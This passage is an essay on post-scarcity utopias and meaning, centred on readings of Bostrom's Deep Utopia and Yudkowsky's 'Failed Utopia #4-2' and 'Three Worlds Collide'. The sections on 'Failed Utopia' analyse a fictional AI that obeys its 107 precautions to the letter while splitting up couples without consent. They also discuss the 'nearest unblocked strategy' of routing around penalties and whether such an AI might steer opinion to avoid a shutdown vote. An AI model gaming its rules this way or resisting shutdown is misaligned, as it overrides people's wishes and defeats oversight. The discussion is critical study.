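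The Grasshopper then imagines a utopia where machines supply any object on request and people have already acquired all knowledge. He concludes that only games would remain worth doing, and that game playing is therefore the ideal of existence. But games would include much of what people now call work. A utopian named John Striver wants to build a house, although he could get one by asking. Because he chooses the slower method for the sake of the activity itself, he is playing a game whose goal is a house. Similarly, a scientist could set out to solve a problem without looking up the answer.

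At the end, Suits seriously challenges his own view. The Grasshopper has a vision in which the builders and scientists decide that a life of mere games is hardly worth living. They convince themselves that handmade houses are more valuable than machine-made ones and that long-solved problems need solving again, and eventually they outlaw the machines. They have everything Suits says they need except the belief that their work is necessary, and they deceive themselves to recover that belief.

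### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) examines what he calls a "post-instrumental" condition, in which human effort is not needed for any practical purpose. He assumes that people have developed superintelligence safely and used it well.

In a review of the book, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains Bostrom's distinction between shallow and deep redundancy. Shallow redundancy means machines do all the jobs. Bostrom thinks education and a richer culture of leisure could mostly solve this problem, and he cites historical precedents. Deep redundancy affects leisure too. People would have no practical reason to exercise if tiny robots could condition the body overnight, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge directly into the brain.

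Bostrom proposes five "rings of defence". The first two are pleasure and richer experience, since enhanced minds could appreciate nature or quantum physics in new ways. The third is doing things for their own sake. The fourth is "artificial purpose", like that of a mountaineer who has no practical need to reach the summit. The last is "sociocultural entanglement", which The Independent illustrates with caring for a loved one or making a gift by hand to express a particular feeling.

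Some of these defences don't require novelty. In a passage that Scott Alexander (2024) quotes in *Book Review*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom grants that a reader might exhaust Shakespeare after a few decades, but says the 162,330th cup of tea may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. The number is one more than Peer's count of table legs, presumably on purpose. Bostrom's point is a fair reply to both Williams and Yudkowsky, because although people get tired of discoveries they have already made, many have drunk tea every day for fifty years without tiring of it.

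Such a life could be pleasant, but it is harder to settle whether it could also be meaningful. Under the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value, which a wholly redundant person can't do. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating the good wouldn't be enough. Hammerton finds the suggestion plausible but says that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against rival theories. Bostrom also doesn't explain how to weigh pleasure against meaning, so readers can't tell whether a large gain in pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning.

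Other writers have concentrated on what people would lose. Agatonović (2025) points out that people have traditionally realized themselves through work, so losing it would take away more than income. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, lists loss of purpose as "ikigai risk", after the Japanese word for what makes life worth living. It leaves open whether artificially preserved meaning could satisfy people.

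Alexander thinks Bostrom's solutions become gimmicky as the demands on them rise. For example, to let people make a difference to each other, one utopian could pledge to be sad unless a second climbs Everest. The first has then helped the second by giving her a reason to climb. Alexander also doubts that sport would survive. If scientists fully understood genetics and training, a computer could tell a weightlifter exactly how much she could lift in two years, leaving little to find out. He wishes Bostrom had set a story in this world, and isn't sure he could write one himself in which people's lives look happy and meaningful from outside.

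### Whether available rescue spoils the effort

The best argument for chosen difficulty is that the person making the effort wants to do the thing herself. Anyone with enough money can already hire a helicopter to the top of Everest, as Alexander says, and climbers don't feel that this makes their climb pointless. A climber wants to have climbed the mountain, and a machine that carries her up can't give her that, so a superintelligence could not do everything better than she can. The same is true of learning to play a sonata or beating a friend at chess. People still play chess, though computers overtook the best human players in the 1990s.

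People also seek out difficulty they could easily avoid. *Do Great Video Games Require Suffering?* (Boyd, 2026) discusses the *Dark Souls* series and its imitators, notoriously hard games that many players love. Players can switch these games off at any moment. *Flappy Bird*, a phone game that went viral in 2014, is an even purer case. According to Scientific American, its obstacles are random and endless, so a player can neither memorize them nor finish the game.

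But these players live in a world where other things depend on them. Someone who comes home from a hospital shift and loses to the same monster thirty times may enjoy the game partly because it doesn't matter. Nobody knows whether she would still enjoy it if nothing else she did mattered. Aristocrats who hunted and played cards while servants did the work are a closer comparison, although they still faced illness and death and had estates to lose.

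A commenter on *Complex Novelty* stated the opposing view as a dilemma. If people could copy an insight directly from one brain to another, learning it that way would involve no true effort, and learning it slowly while pretending the quick way didn't exist would bring no true victory. Suits would reply that the slow learner doesn't have to pretend, since she can know about the shortcut and decline it, as a golfer does. That reply works if she wants to find the answer for herself, but not if she wanted to be the one who gave it to people who needed it.

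The objection is strongest when effort is supposed to help someone. A doctor can't treat her work as a game if a machine could heal the patient tonight, because the patient would have to stay ill while she played. Yudkowsky's cancer researcher has to accept the alien's cure for the same reason. Many of the purposes people care about most involve feeding a family, curing the sick or protecting someone from danger. People value this work for what it prevents, so challenges they choose for themselves can't replace it, however exciting they are.

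If Everest means nothing to a climber without a real risk of death, she needs somewhere the machines won't save her. Alexander likes Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones where utopia is suspended and people who die stay dead. But Alexander asks what should happen if a climber falls into a crevasse, changes her mind and begs for help. She could agree on a safe word beforehand, but then she would know that rescue was available. Without one, the machines would have to let her die even though they could easily save her.

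Caroline's Death Contracts restore only part of the danger, because she gives up early rescue but doesn't risk her life. Even a zone with permanent death wouldn't make the climb necessary, since she would have chosen the danger and could have stayed at home and lost nothing.

Forgetting would hide this last difficulty. Alexander imagines a person living as Napoleon for a century, with little or no memory of being anyone else. Similarly, in Williams's alternative reading of his final chapter, Prime Intellect stages the empty world, and as far as the people inside can tell, nobody is coming to help them. This solves the problem completely if effort is spoiled only by knowing that rescue is available. But if people want their struggles to be what they seem, it deceives them, and someone who has forgotten that she agreed to it can't withdraw her consent.

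So chosen difficulty seems able to replace necessary difficulty when a person cares about what she herself does or becomes, but not when she wants to relieve a need that a machine could meet sooner. Bostrom's sociocultural entanglement doesn't fit neatly into either case. If a man wants his brother's company, only his brother can meet that need, and nobody created it to give the brother something to do. People could still be needed in this way however much is automated, as long as they still want one another in particular and the machine doesn't offer them someone they would like better.

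## One goal and 107 prohibitions: Failed Utopia #4-2

The AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2" offers people someone they would like better. Stephen Grass, a happily married man, wakes in a windowless stone cell where things fall too slowly. His scars have faded and a fingertip he lost long ago has grown back, but his wedding ring is gone. A weeping woman sits in a corner, more beautiful than anyone he has ever met, including his wife. She begs him not to blame her. She tells him that she is flesh and blood and has feelings, but that she came into existence five minutes ago.

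A withered figure appears and explains that it is the AI the "wise fool" raised from infancy, and that it grew up in about three hours. It has reversed Stephen's ageing, changed his body so he will thrive on cake and cookies, and set guards in the air that prevent lethal violence. It tells him that men and women can make each other somewhat happy but not most happy, so it has sent all the men to one place and all the women to another, and created companions for both. It calls the men's companions verthandi, a name from Norse mythology. It says that Stephen's wife, Helen, and his daughter, Lisa, are well and will have long and happy lives. He will not be able to travel to them for decades, and by then things between them will have changed. The AI expects humanity to be considerably happier starting in about a week.

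Stephen asks the AI to die. Nearly everyone else has already asked the same, and moments later it vanishes. The door opens, and he staggers out and vomits onto the new grass of Mars.

The idea comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009), which argues that evolution made men and women attractive to each other without making them good at keeping each other happy. The distribution of how often men want sex doesn't match the distribution for women, and he expects the same of many other traits. He imagines men and women retreating to opposite sides of the galaxy with artificial lovers, and finds this "kind of sad". His main objection is that these lovers would have no consciousness. Love between two minds is one of the most complicated things people do, so replacing one with a machine would make human life simpler and poorer.

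That objection doesn't apply to the story, because the companions are conscious. Stephen's new partner is a real person whom he could come to love. But he has still lost Helen and his daughter, and he had no choice about it.

### The design as a formula

The programmer wished for people to be happy, and he thought this wish included all others. He then added 107 precautions for the AI to follow while making them happy.

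Let F(p) be the total future happiness the AI expects from a plan *p*. For each precaution *i*, let cᵢ(p) be 0 if the plan obeys it and 1 if the plan breaks it. The AI then chooses *p* to

maximize F(p), subject to cᵢ(p) = 0 for every *i* from 1 to 107.

Unlike Prime Intellect, whose duty to prevent harm is never finished in an ordinary world, this AI can satisfy all 107 precautions by, for example, doing nothing. It acts only because of its goal, F. It compares the plans that break no rule by happiness alone, so anything else people care about matters only if it affects their happiness or happens to be on the list of precautions.

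The word "future" matters too, because people no longer age. Suppose Stephen gets 7 points of happiness a week from a good marriage and 8 from a made-to-measure companion, but scores −50 in the first week after the separation. He ends that week 57 points behind where the marriage would have left him, then makes up one point each week. The totals are equal after 58 weeks, and from then on the separation is ahead. If he lives for centuries, even a tiny weekly gain can outweigh almost any amount of grief at the start.

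### How the plan gets past the rules

Yudkowsky mentions only a few of the precautions. The programmer made the AI never want to lie, "arrange lives like flowers" or, above all, tamper with people's minds and personalities.

The AI scrupulously follows the rule against lying. It tells Stephen that it has broken up his marriage, that Helen will not stay faithful to him and that it is evil. But the rule doesn't require it to ask him first, and by the time he hears the truth, he can't act on it. The AI won't describe itself as an "Artificial Intelligence", because Stephen has so many false ideas about the term that it would mislead him. The woman it created uses the term instead, but the AI dismisses this because it did not choose for her to say it. It apparently applies the rule only to its own statements, not to everything it causes others to say.

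The ban on arranging lives is harder to reconcile with what the AI does. It gives Stephen a mild climate and food that is easy to gather, but no industry, so he and his neighbours will have to rebuild science and technology. It learned from the programmer's stories that hard work raises people up and that love lasts while possessions are soon forgotten, and it has provided for both work and love. After that it leaves people to make their own choices. Presumably it takes the rule to forbid only scripting their lives event by event. Few people would read the rule that way, since choosing a planet and a partner for everyone alive is also arranging their lives.

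The ban on tampering with minds helps cause the separation. The AI says that men's and women's desires are too far apart to reconcile without touching their minds, which it does not want to do. In *Interpersonal Entanglement*, Yudkowsky favoured the kind of change this rule forbids. He bet that a few psychological nudges to both sexes could solve 90% of the needless frustrations in relationships for large parts of the population, without giving people partners tailored to them. Such nudges might have kept Stephen and Helen together, but the programmer's most important precaution ruled them out, so the AI chose something much more drastic that the list allowed.

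### Why a longer list may not help

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on the AI alignment reference website Arbital, describes this problem in general terms. Suppose an AI prefers plan X, and its programmers add a penalty that rules X out. The AI then looks for the best remaining plan. This is often a plan similar to X that barely avoids the penalty, because whatever made X score well tends to make similar plans score well too.

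The page's example is an AI that maximizes human happiness and gradually becomes more intelligent. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage, but later it begins to think of drugs.

| What the AI plans | What the programmers then penalize |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | The AI giving people heroin |
| Give them cocaine | The AI giving people any drug on the current list of banned drugs |
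| Invent a new happiness drug | The AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people |
| Build a separate machine to administer heroin | Any machine forcing heroin on people |
| Pay humans to administer it | Anyone forcing such drugs on people |
| Advertise heroin so that people take it willingly | AIs persuading people to use drugs |

After the last penalty, the AI goes back to the garbage and all seems well. It keeps getting smarter until nobody can edit it against its will. Then it notices that it could alter human brains so that they produce very high levels of their own opiates.

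According to Arbital, this pattern should be expected only when an AI searches for whatever brings about its goal, the world is too varied for anyone to list all the relevant options, and the AI lacks a complete description of what people value. In tic-tac-toe, a ban on the centre square works because there are only nine squares, and no other square can turn out to be the centre. Chess has far too many positions to list, but programmers don't need to forbid bad moves one by one because they have an exact definition of winning, which nobody has for a good life.

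People do something similar when a new law closes a profitable loophole and they move to a scheme that is barely legal. A commenter on the blog post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives the example of Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that devised strategies for a naval wargame. According to the commenter, Eurisko repeatedly found a nearby alternative when a rule change blocked its approach.

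Stephen's world had no such series of repairs. The programmer wrote his list while the AI was still young and weak, partly in response to methods it "innocently imagined" for making people happy, such as drugs and pleasant lies. A few hours later, the AI could move half of humanity to another planet, and nobody had time to add to the list.

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) explains why the result can be so extreme. A system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values, even if people care about those variables. Contact between men and women is one of them. F gives it no value of its own, and apparently no precaution protects it. If reducing contact allows a slightly happier arrangement, the AI has no reason to stop before contact reaches zero.

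Two blog posts dispute how general this is. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that the claim is less obvious when a system only has to bring its target variables to plausible values, rather than maximize them. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that extreme values are likely only if the system knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. Neither objection applies to Stephen's AI, which maximizes and is confident of its predictions. But an AI unsure how people would react might have tried the separation on a few volunteers first.

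### Changing what people want from outside

Stephen's desires in ten years will depend on his desires now and on what happens to him in the meantime. A ban on editing his mind protects only his current desires. Someone who moves abroad for work may no longer want to go home after ten years, even though nobody has edited her mind.

The AI controls nearly everything that will happen to Stephen. It has given him a partner who suits him better than any human could, and it has put Helen out of reach for decades. One reader was most horrified that by the time men and women can build spacecraft, they will be too happy where they are to want to reunite. He thought that even people's deepest values might not survive in surroundings that a superintelligence had designed to change them.

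The programmer could not have fixed this by forbidding everything that changes a mind, because every conversation does that. He would have needed to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence, which is much harder than recognizing brain surgery. Directly editing a mind is alarming largely because somebody else decides what the person will want. The AI made that decision for Stephen when it chose where he would live and with whom.

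### Why Stephen's objection does not count

Stephen asks the AI whether it understands that he doesn't want this. It replies that it can predict every argument he will make. It also knows how humans would have wished to program it if they had known the consequences, but says, "I was not programmed to care." People disagree about whether a real machine could understand so much and still behave this way, but the behaviour is consistent with the formula. Stephen's refusal is evidence that he will be unhappy for a while, which slightly lowers F, and it has no other effect.

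The programmer deliberately left out a veto because he realized that people can be wrong about what will make them happy. A child who screams at the thought of moving may love the new house, and a parent would be foolish to decide based on the screaming.

But the AI concedes that Stephen isn't really mistaken. He made promises to Helen and would not willingly break them, even if he would be happier for it. The programmer denied people a veto so that their errors about happiness wouldn't get in the AI's way, but this also made the AI ignore every wish for something other than happiness. He had assumed that happiness contained all other wishes, so he had no reason to think there were any such wishes to protect.

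### The shutdown at 90%

One of the 107 precautions requires the AI to die once 90% of the human species has asked it to. When Stephen asks, about 89.8% have done so. Since the species includes babies, almost everyone old enough to talk must have asked.

The shutdown stops the AI from doing anything more, and the AI tells Stephen to be glad that it did not last longer. But everything it has already done remains. People stay young and keep their new companions, and men and women are still on different planets. The rule also removes the only thing that could have taken Stephen home that night, so he has to wait until people have rebuilt enough industry for space travel.

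Some readers wondered why the programmer hadn't chosen 70% or 50%. A lower threshold would have made little difference, because the AI told people what it had done only after it had finished, when it was too late to prevent it. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory also finds out after the fact. The precaution would have protected Stephen only if it had required the AI to ask before acting.

The threshold also works only because people are still in shock. The missing 0.2% is about 14 million people, based on the 2009 population of about 6.8 billion. If those people had hesitated for two weeks, many of the others might have withdrawn their requests, since the AI expected people to be happier by then. One reader thought the story would have been more disturbing if the number had fallen as people grew comfortable, leaving Stephen among the few who still objected.

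Another reader thought the story was inconsistent, because an AI that can predict every argument should have foreseen the shutdown and avoided it. Yudkowsky replied that he had assumed the AI simply shuts down if the condition is met and attaches no value to the shutdown itself. He added that if the programmer had been foolish enough to give the shutdown a very high score, the AI might have done everything in the story just to get people to ask for its death.

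This doesn't fully answer the objection. An AI that maximizes happiness would still have a reason to survive if it could go on making people happier. It might have introduced the changes gradually and kept the requests below 90%. The AI's behaviour makes sense if separating everyone at once produces more happiness than any slower plan, or if another precaution prevents it from managing what people think of it, but the story leaves open whether either is true.

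Another suggestion was that the AI should put everything back before it dies. But by then it has created billions of companions who can feel and suffer. Returning Stephen to Helen would mean abandoning the woman in the cell or destroying her, and she had no more choice about being there than he did.

### Men, women and everyone else

The most serious criticism concerns the story's assumptions about gender and sexuality. One reader wrote that it seems to assume that everyone is either a man or a woman and heterosexual, and that people have no use for the other sex except romance. He thought even a five-year-old would ask about his friends who are girls, and he found it telling that neither the superintelligence nor Stephen mentions any female colleagues or friends. Because of this story and the treatment of gender elsewhere in the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long collection of essays, he would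 not recommend the collection without large disclaimers.

Other readers replied that the story lasts perhaps ten minutes, that Stephen is in shock throughout, and that the AI is supposed to have gone wrong, so its views are not the author's. These points reasonably explain Stephen's silence, but they explain less well the behaviour of the AI, which claims to be maximizing happiness. The reason it gives for the separation concerns only romance, but the separation also takes Lisa from her father. If Stephen would be happier with both his daughter and his new companion, the AI has fallen short of its own goal, and Yudkowsky doesn't explain why it couldn't have given him both.

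The plan also makes little sense for gay and bisexual people. The AI says it has sent all the men to Mars, so a gay man would presumably arrive there with his husband. If the AI thinks people must live apart from any human who might compete with their new companion, dividing them by sex isn't enough. One reader worked out that each gay person would need a separate planet.

Research on sex differences gives some reason to doubt the AI's premise. The magazine article *The forbidden truth about sex differences*, in The Argument, describes a 2012 analysis of 13 studies covering 13,301 people and 122 traits and behaviours. The researchers tested whether men and women form two distinct clusters or lie along a continuum, and found that most differences, including those in sexual behaviour, were matters of degree. The exceptions were a handful of measures such as physical strength and body size.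 The AI's talk of one pattern of desire for men and another for women is therefore misleading. Yudkowsky makes a weaker claim in his essay, which could still be true because two distributions can overlap a great deal and have different averages.

The plot doesn't really depend on differences between men and women. A partner designed for Stephen by a superintelligence will probably suit him better than any existing human of either sex. A reader proposed a version with no artificial companions, in which the AI calculates that everyone would be happier with a different human partner, breaks up every couple and moves the former partners to different planets. That version applies equally to gay and straight couples, and it keeps the most important part of the story, in which the AI ends relationships people value because it has found them something more enjoyable.

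### Would nobody have thought of marriage?

One reader objected that a programmer who wrote 107 precautions would surely have included one about breaking up marriages. Marriage is an obvious thing to consider, and this programmer had even taught his AI that love lights up a person's life. But he taught it this as a fact about what makes people happy, so the AI treats love as a source of happiness and will replace it with any source that produces more.

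A precaution about marriage might have saved Stephen's, depending on its wording. If it only forbade the AI to end marriages, the AI could have left every couple at home and introduced the companions as new neighbours. One reader suspected that a verthandi could win a husband over without the AI separating the couple first. The AI would then not have ended the marriage itself, just as it did not call itself an "Artificial Intelligence". Another reader was amused that people were proposing precautions 108, 109 and 110, as if one more layer would be enough.

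The list might work better as a set of examples. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* discusses whether an AI could study enough specific prohibitions to work out unwritten ones, such as a ban on imprisoning small children. A person who read rules against lying, arranging lives and editing minds would quickly guess that the programmer wanted people to run their own lives. The post leaves open whether the method would work, and raises the concern that the AI might simply learn to manipulate the humans. Stephen's AI already knows what people would have wanted, but it was built to obey the 107 precautions as written rather than learn from them.

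Arbital recommends listing the kinds of action an AI may take, rather than those it may not. Such a list might include curing diseases, and nobody would have put dividing humanity on it. But the AI could not use good methods that its programmers had failed to think of.

It is also doubtful that anyone competent would build an AI like Stephen's. A commenter on the Arbital page thinks people are unlikely to build systems that maximize something and rule out bad results with improvised penalties, because the approach looks "totally doomed". The page itself puts more emphasis on the risk that developers under pressure to make their current system behave will add whatever patch works at the time. *How likely the AI that knows it's evil?* similarly objects that the story's programmer does almost all the work needed for a good AI and then makes one very stupid mistake, when he could have told the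 AI to reprogram itself as people would have wished.

After some readers said they would happily live in this world, Yudkowsky commented that the scenario "is not supposed to be probable or attainable", and that most programmers this stupid would just kill everyone. Stephen's programmer got a superintelligence to understand human happiness, tell the truth and leave people's minds alone on the first attempt. A mistake in defining "people" or "happy" might have left nobody alive to ask for the AI's death.

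## Changing people so that they are happy: Three Worlds Collide

The AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2" may not tamper with anyone's mind, so it rearranges the world around people instead. The Super Happy People, the alien benefactors of "Three Worlds Collide", have no such rule, and they plan to end suffering by altering those who suffer. Parts of their plan are clear cases of *value rewriting*, which means making people content by changing what they want instead of giving them what they want.

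In his foreword to *Three Worlds Collide*, Yudkowsky recalls that the novella was popular and widely criticized. Readers argued at length over whether the aliens' offer was fair and whether humanity should have taken it.

### Three species meet at a star

A human research ship sets out from the colony planet Huygens to look at a star that has just flared up. A trained administrator called Akon is effectively its captain. Ships in this future travel through starlines, which are wormholes near stars. The flare shows up on every starline leading to that star, so it also attracts two alien ships.

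The crew names the first species the Babyeaters. In *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the ship's psychologist works out how they came to be this way. Their ancestors had hundreds of young at a time and kept them in shared pens, but couldn't grow enough food for them all. Each parent gained by adding more young to the pen, because more of the survivors would be its own. But the tribe did better if the adults ate most of the young and raised the rest well. Tribes therefore punished any parent who hid a child or went easy on its own children, and the emotions that enforced this rule later became the basis of Babyeater honour and friendship. Their word for "good" literally means eating children, and their symbol for "wrong" also means mercy.

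The children are old enough to talk, and they run from the adults, protest and scream. Their parents love them and consider it noble to overcome that love. Only about one child in a hundred survives. The Babyeaters could have used their technology to have one child each, but they chose to keep what they call the winnowing. Later, the ship's engineer discovers that the children's crystal brains resist digestion, so a child takes about a month to die.

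The Babyeaters are decent by their own standards. They have had no wars since they finished adopting science, and they don't fire on the human ship. They compose a long, poetic argument to persuade the humans to eat their own children, claiming among other things that having hundreds of young and eating most of them would speed up human evolution. The ship's pilot asks whether the Babyeaters have ever tried having thousands. They haven't, though they easily could, which suggests that they care about the winnowing for its own sake and thought of the evolutionary argument afterwards.

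The Super Happies arrive next. A single biological system seems to carry both their genes and their thoughts, so they share thoughts by having sex. They also feel what others feel. Once they had the technology, they abolished bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict among themselves. When their crew learns about the Babyeater children, nearly all become too distressed to keep working, and an officer, the Lady 3rd Kiritsugu, takes command with her two sisters.

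She is also distressed that humans have kept their pain when they have the technology to get rid of much of it. She tells Akon that when a child anywhere suffers and calls for the pain to stop, her species will answer, even if that takes 65,536 ships.

### The terms of the offer

The Lady 3rd proposes a compromise that combines the three species' "utility functions", which score outcomes by how good they are according to somebody's values. She wants the species to "satisfice" each other's values, meaning that each would find the others acceptable, though not ideal. Any species that has to change would receive something in return.

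| Species | What it would change about itself | What it would get or keep |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eat their young only before they become conscious; lose bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble | A hunt that looks much the same; two other species that also eat their young |
| Humans | Lose bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble; have extra infants and eat most of them just before they become conscious | A new kind of shared feeling, which the Super Happies expect to deepen love; neighbours who make art and jokes that humans enjoy |
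| Super Happies | Have and eat extra infants in the same way; learn to want more complex pleasures; learn to make art that humans like; acquire a sense of humour, but still never lie | About as much pleasure as before; an end to the suffering they now share; sex with humans by mechanical means |

The infant-eating is a concession to the Babyeaters. They think a species that eats its young is better than one that doesn't, so they would think the universe had improved if humans and Super Happies took up the practice. Art and humour are included as a concession to the humans.

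The Babyeaters' part of the deal is a small example of a wish granted too literally. The Lady 3rd suggests giving the non-conscious young an instinct to flee and scream, and even to make simple spoken objections. The adults would still eat their young, but they would no longer sacrifice anyone. In *[SEQ RERUN] Three Worlds Decide (5/8)*, a later discussion of this instalment, a reader pointed out that the Babyeaters want it to hurt when they eat the children they love. A parent who knew that its young felt nothing would have no love to overcome.

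The Super Happies change themselves much less deeply. They mostly add things, such as jokes and a taste for complexity, on the condition that their total pleasure does not fall significantly. They care most about pleasure, so this condition exempts their central value from the compromise, an exemption that neither of the other species gets.

### Humans as somebody else's Babyeaters

Before the third ship arrives, several human officers are ready to go to war for the Babyeater children. They accept that the adults sincerely approve of the winnowing, but think outsiders may step in because the children don't. The Lady 3rd applies the same reasoning to humans. Human adults may have elaborate theories about why a life should contain some pain, but a child in pain only wants it to stop. If the Babyeater adults' approval doesn't excuse the winnowing, it is hard to see why human adults' approval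 should excuse their children's pain.

Akon first looks for a contradiction in her position. He argues that the Super Happies choose to share other people's pain, so they too must think that pain is sometimes better than pleasure. She replies that they have a general ability to feel what others feel. They never made an exception for pain because they hadn't expected to meet a spacefaring species that still suffered.

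One reader thought Akon should have borrowed this answer and said that humans don't treasure pain, but don't know how to remove it without damaging other things they value. The Super Happies could then offer to remove it, but humans would have good reason to doubt that the aliens could do so safely. The aliens' first message to the ship included a pornographic film in which a woman's baby was repeatedly pushed back into her, because they had assumed that humans enjoyed childbirth and would want to prolong it.

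The obvious difference between the two cases is that a month of dying in a parent's stomach is far worse than a broken finger that a doctor has partly numbed. Humans could consistently hold that outsiders should intervene only against extreme suffering, which would allow them to rescue the Babyeater children and tell the Super Happies to leave human children alone. But the Super Happies think much milder suffering also justifies intervention, and they might well find it suspicious that humans set the threshold just above what they allow their own children to suffer.

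A second difference is that nearly every human child grows up and can say whether the pain was worth it. The Babyeaters who grow up also approve of the winnowing, but for each of them about 99 others died before they could give an opinion. This counts in the humans' favour, though less than it may seem, because Babyeater children come to approve of the winnowing as they acquire adult emotions, and human adults may come to accept pain in a similar way.

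The symmetry is weakest in the remedy. A child who cries because her finger hurts has a claim to better pain relief, but her crying doesn't justify abolishing her parents' romantic troubles, let alone making them eat infants. One reader suggested switching pain off for everyone by default and letting people switch it on later if they wanted it. That would address the children's complaint and still let adults choose.

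The Super Happies could tolerate such an arrangement. The Lady 3rd says that if they met a species they couldn't repair, they would alter their own empathy so that they no longer shared its pain but still had an urge to relieve it. They could do this for humans who chose to keep their pain, but they treat it as a last resort.

A remedy that mild would not work for the Babyeaters. If the humans rescued the children without altering their minds, the children would grow up wanting to eat their own young. The pilot proposes changing the Babyeaters' genes so that they have only one child at a time, but the psychologist replies that they would loathe themselves for being unable to eat babies. Humans therefore have a better excuse for altering Babyeaters than the Super Happies have for altering human adults.

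The Ship's Confessor, an officer who guards the crew's sanity and may not command, tells Akon that neither species is evidence that humanity went wrong. When humans ask what is right, they are asking about the things humans care about, and the aliens are asking other questions, whatever word the translation program uses. The aliens' horror at humanity therefore does not, by itself, prove that humans are wrong. This passage illustrates the author's view of ethics more directly than any other in the novella.

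But Akon himself worries that, even by human standards, he can't explain why humans only partly numb the pain of a screaming ten-year-old with a broken finger. A reader noticed that this breaks the symmetry in favour of the Super Happies. Their values can look to a human like a purer version of human ones, whereas human values don't appeal to the Babyeaters at all. Humans therefore have their own reasons to take the Super Happies' criticism seriously, even if they reject the solution.

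### Whether a bargain is fair because everyone gives something up

Akon is impressed by how fair the Super Happies are. His crew's best plan was to alter the Babyeater children so that they wouldn't want to eat babies, sterilize the adults, and imprison or kill those who resisted. Nobody had considered offering the Babyeaters anything in return. He also suspects that the Super Happies would have proposed the same terms from a weaker position, while humans in a stronger position might have imposed their will.

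A reader asked why the Super Happies would adopt some of the Babyeaters' morality even after the Babyeaters had turned them down. Yudkowsky replied that the Super Happies were being nice. He called them "as nice as an alien species can possibly get" while still being irrevocably opposed to human values, and said that some of his readers had come to agree with them.

The Superhappies' niceness shows that they mean well, but it doesn't make the bargain fair. Suppose a supermarket chain tells a village baker that they are going to merge their recipes. He will stop making his rye bread, and the chain will start selling one of his buns. Both sides give something up, but if the baker would have preferred no deal and couldn't refuse, he is still worse off, however carefully the chain makes the bun.

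Akon can't refuse either. His officers estimate that the Super Happies think fifteen to thirty times as fast as humans. Their ship grows by 2% an hour as it absorbs dust and energy, so it can split in two every 35 hours. Nobody knows how to close a starline. When the pilot rejects the offer, the psychologist quietly tells him she doesn't think refusing is an option.

A reader asked how the Super Happies could call their terms fair when they had written them and the Babyeaters had rejected them. He thought the Super Happies should have improved their offer until the Babyeaters would accept, and then negotiated from there. Whether each side would prefer the deal to no deal, judged by its current values, is a better test of fairness than the number of concessions. But there may be no offer that the Babyeaters would accept, and their children would die while the Super Happies looked for one.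 Requiring consent would give the adults a veto over the children's rescue. What is happening to the children may therefore justify force, but compensating the adults does not.

The goal of satisficing has a further problem. The Super Happies decide what counts as acceptable and also alter the minds that will judge the result, so they could ensure that nobody complains.

Akon warns the Lady 3rd that he can't speak for all of humanity. She asks whether he is an exceptional decision-maker, and when he says not particularly, she infers that others would decide as he did. She may be right, but predicting that people would agree doesn't give her their consent, just as a surgeon who knows that nine in ten patients accept an operation still has to ask each one.

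Readers in *[SEQ RERUN] Three Worlds Decide (5/8)* were disappointed by how little Akon asked for. One thought he should have told the Super Happies that many people would kill themselves because of the offer, and that an exceptional person might have found a better answer. The same reader suggested that humans should have asked for the Super Happies' way of sharing feelings before bargaining, so that both sides would understand each other equally well. Another replied that this underestimates how alien the Super Happies are, since they can't easily separate communication from sex.

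The Lady 3rd urges Akon to decide quickly because Babyeater children are dying. That is a good reason to hurry over the Babyeaters, but not over the humans. She expects to spend several weeks transforming the Babyeaters first, and she could have used that time to ask people what they wanted. Several readers would have gone further and let individuals of all three species choose their own changes, since the offer treats each species as if it had a single will.

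### What repeated mergers would do

Another reader wondered what would happen to the Super Happies if they kept meeting new species and compromising with each one. To illustrate with an invented figure, suppose each contact replaces 20% of a species' current values, spread evenly. After *n* contacts, the share of its original values that remains is 0.8 to the power *n*.

The second column below gives the figures if the species instead exempts 40% of its values from every compromise, much as the Super Happies exempt pleasure.

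| Contacts | Original values left, nothing exempt | Original values left, 40% exempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 88% |
| 5 | 33% | 60% |
| 10 | 11% | 46% |
| 20 | 1% | 41% |

The species keeps four-fifths of its values in each merger, so each one looks moderate. But it enters each negotiation with the values the last merger left it, and by the tenth, nobody represents the values it started with. Its partners' contributions shrink in the same way, with the first partner's share falling from 20% of the mixture to less than 3% after the tenth merger.

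The reader had in mind newcomers who would all change the civilization in similar ways. Their contributions would then add up instead of diluting each other, and after ten contacts the merged civilization would be about 89% like the newcomers. If the newcomers had little in common, it would become a patchwork that none of them would have designed.

The percentages are only illustrative, because values don't really come in equal units. Comparing the columns is more informative. It shows that, in the long run, what a species exempts matters far more than how much it concedes each time. After many mergers, the Super Happies would still be devoted to pleasure but might have almost lost the sense of humour they acquired to please humans.

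### Two endings

The crew finds a possible escape in the Babyeaters' scientific records, which list one physical constant at ten billion times its value in human textbooks. Human physicists had hidden the true value because it implies that any ship with a medium-sized drive can blow up a star. Destroying the star where the ships met would kill everyone aboard but cut humanity off from the Super Happies. It would also cut the Super Happies off from the Babyeaters, whose children would go on dying. Akon is unwilling to let that happen, so he accepts the offer. When he says he isn't allied with the Babyeater ship, the Super Happies immediately destroy it.

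Yudkowsky then challenged his readers to work out the second of two endings he had written. It would become the true ending only if a commenter did so before he posted the first. A reader suggested destroying the sun of Huygens, the colony the humans had come from. This would cut humanity's only starline to the meeting place, protecting humanity while leaving the Super Happies free to reach the Babyeaters.

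In the first ending, "Last Tears", the Super Happies come to Earth. A quarter of the human ship's crew have killed themselves, and so have many people on Earth, often after killing their children. The Super Happies have kept their side of the bargain. Their ship looked hideous to humans when the species met, but the ships that come to Earth are beautiful. Akon pinches himself hard, feels pain for the last time and cries as a capsule carries him up to one of the ships. In the last line, he lives happily ever after.

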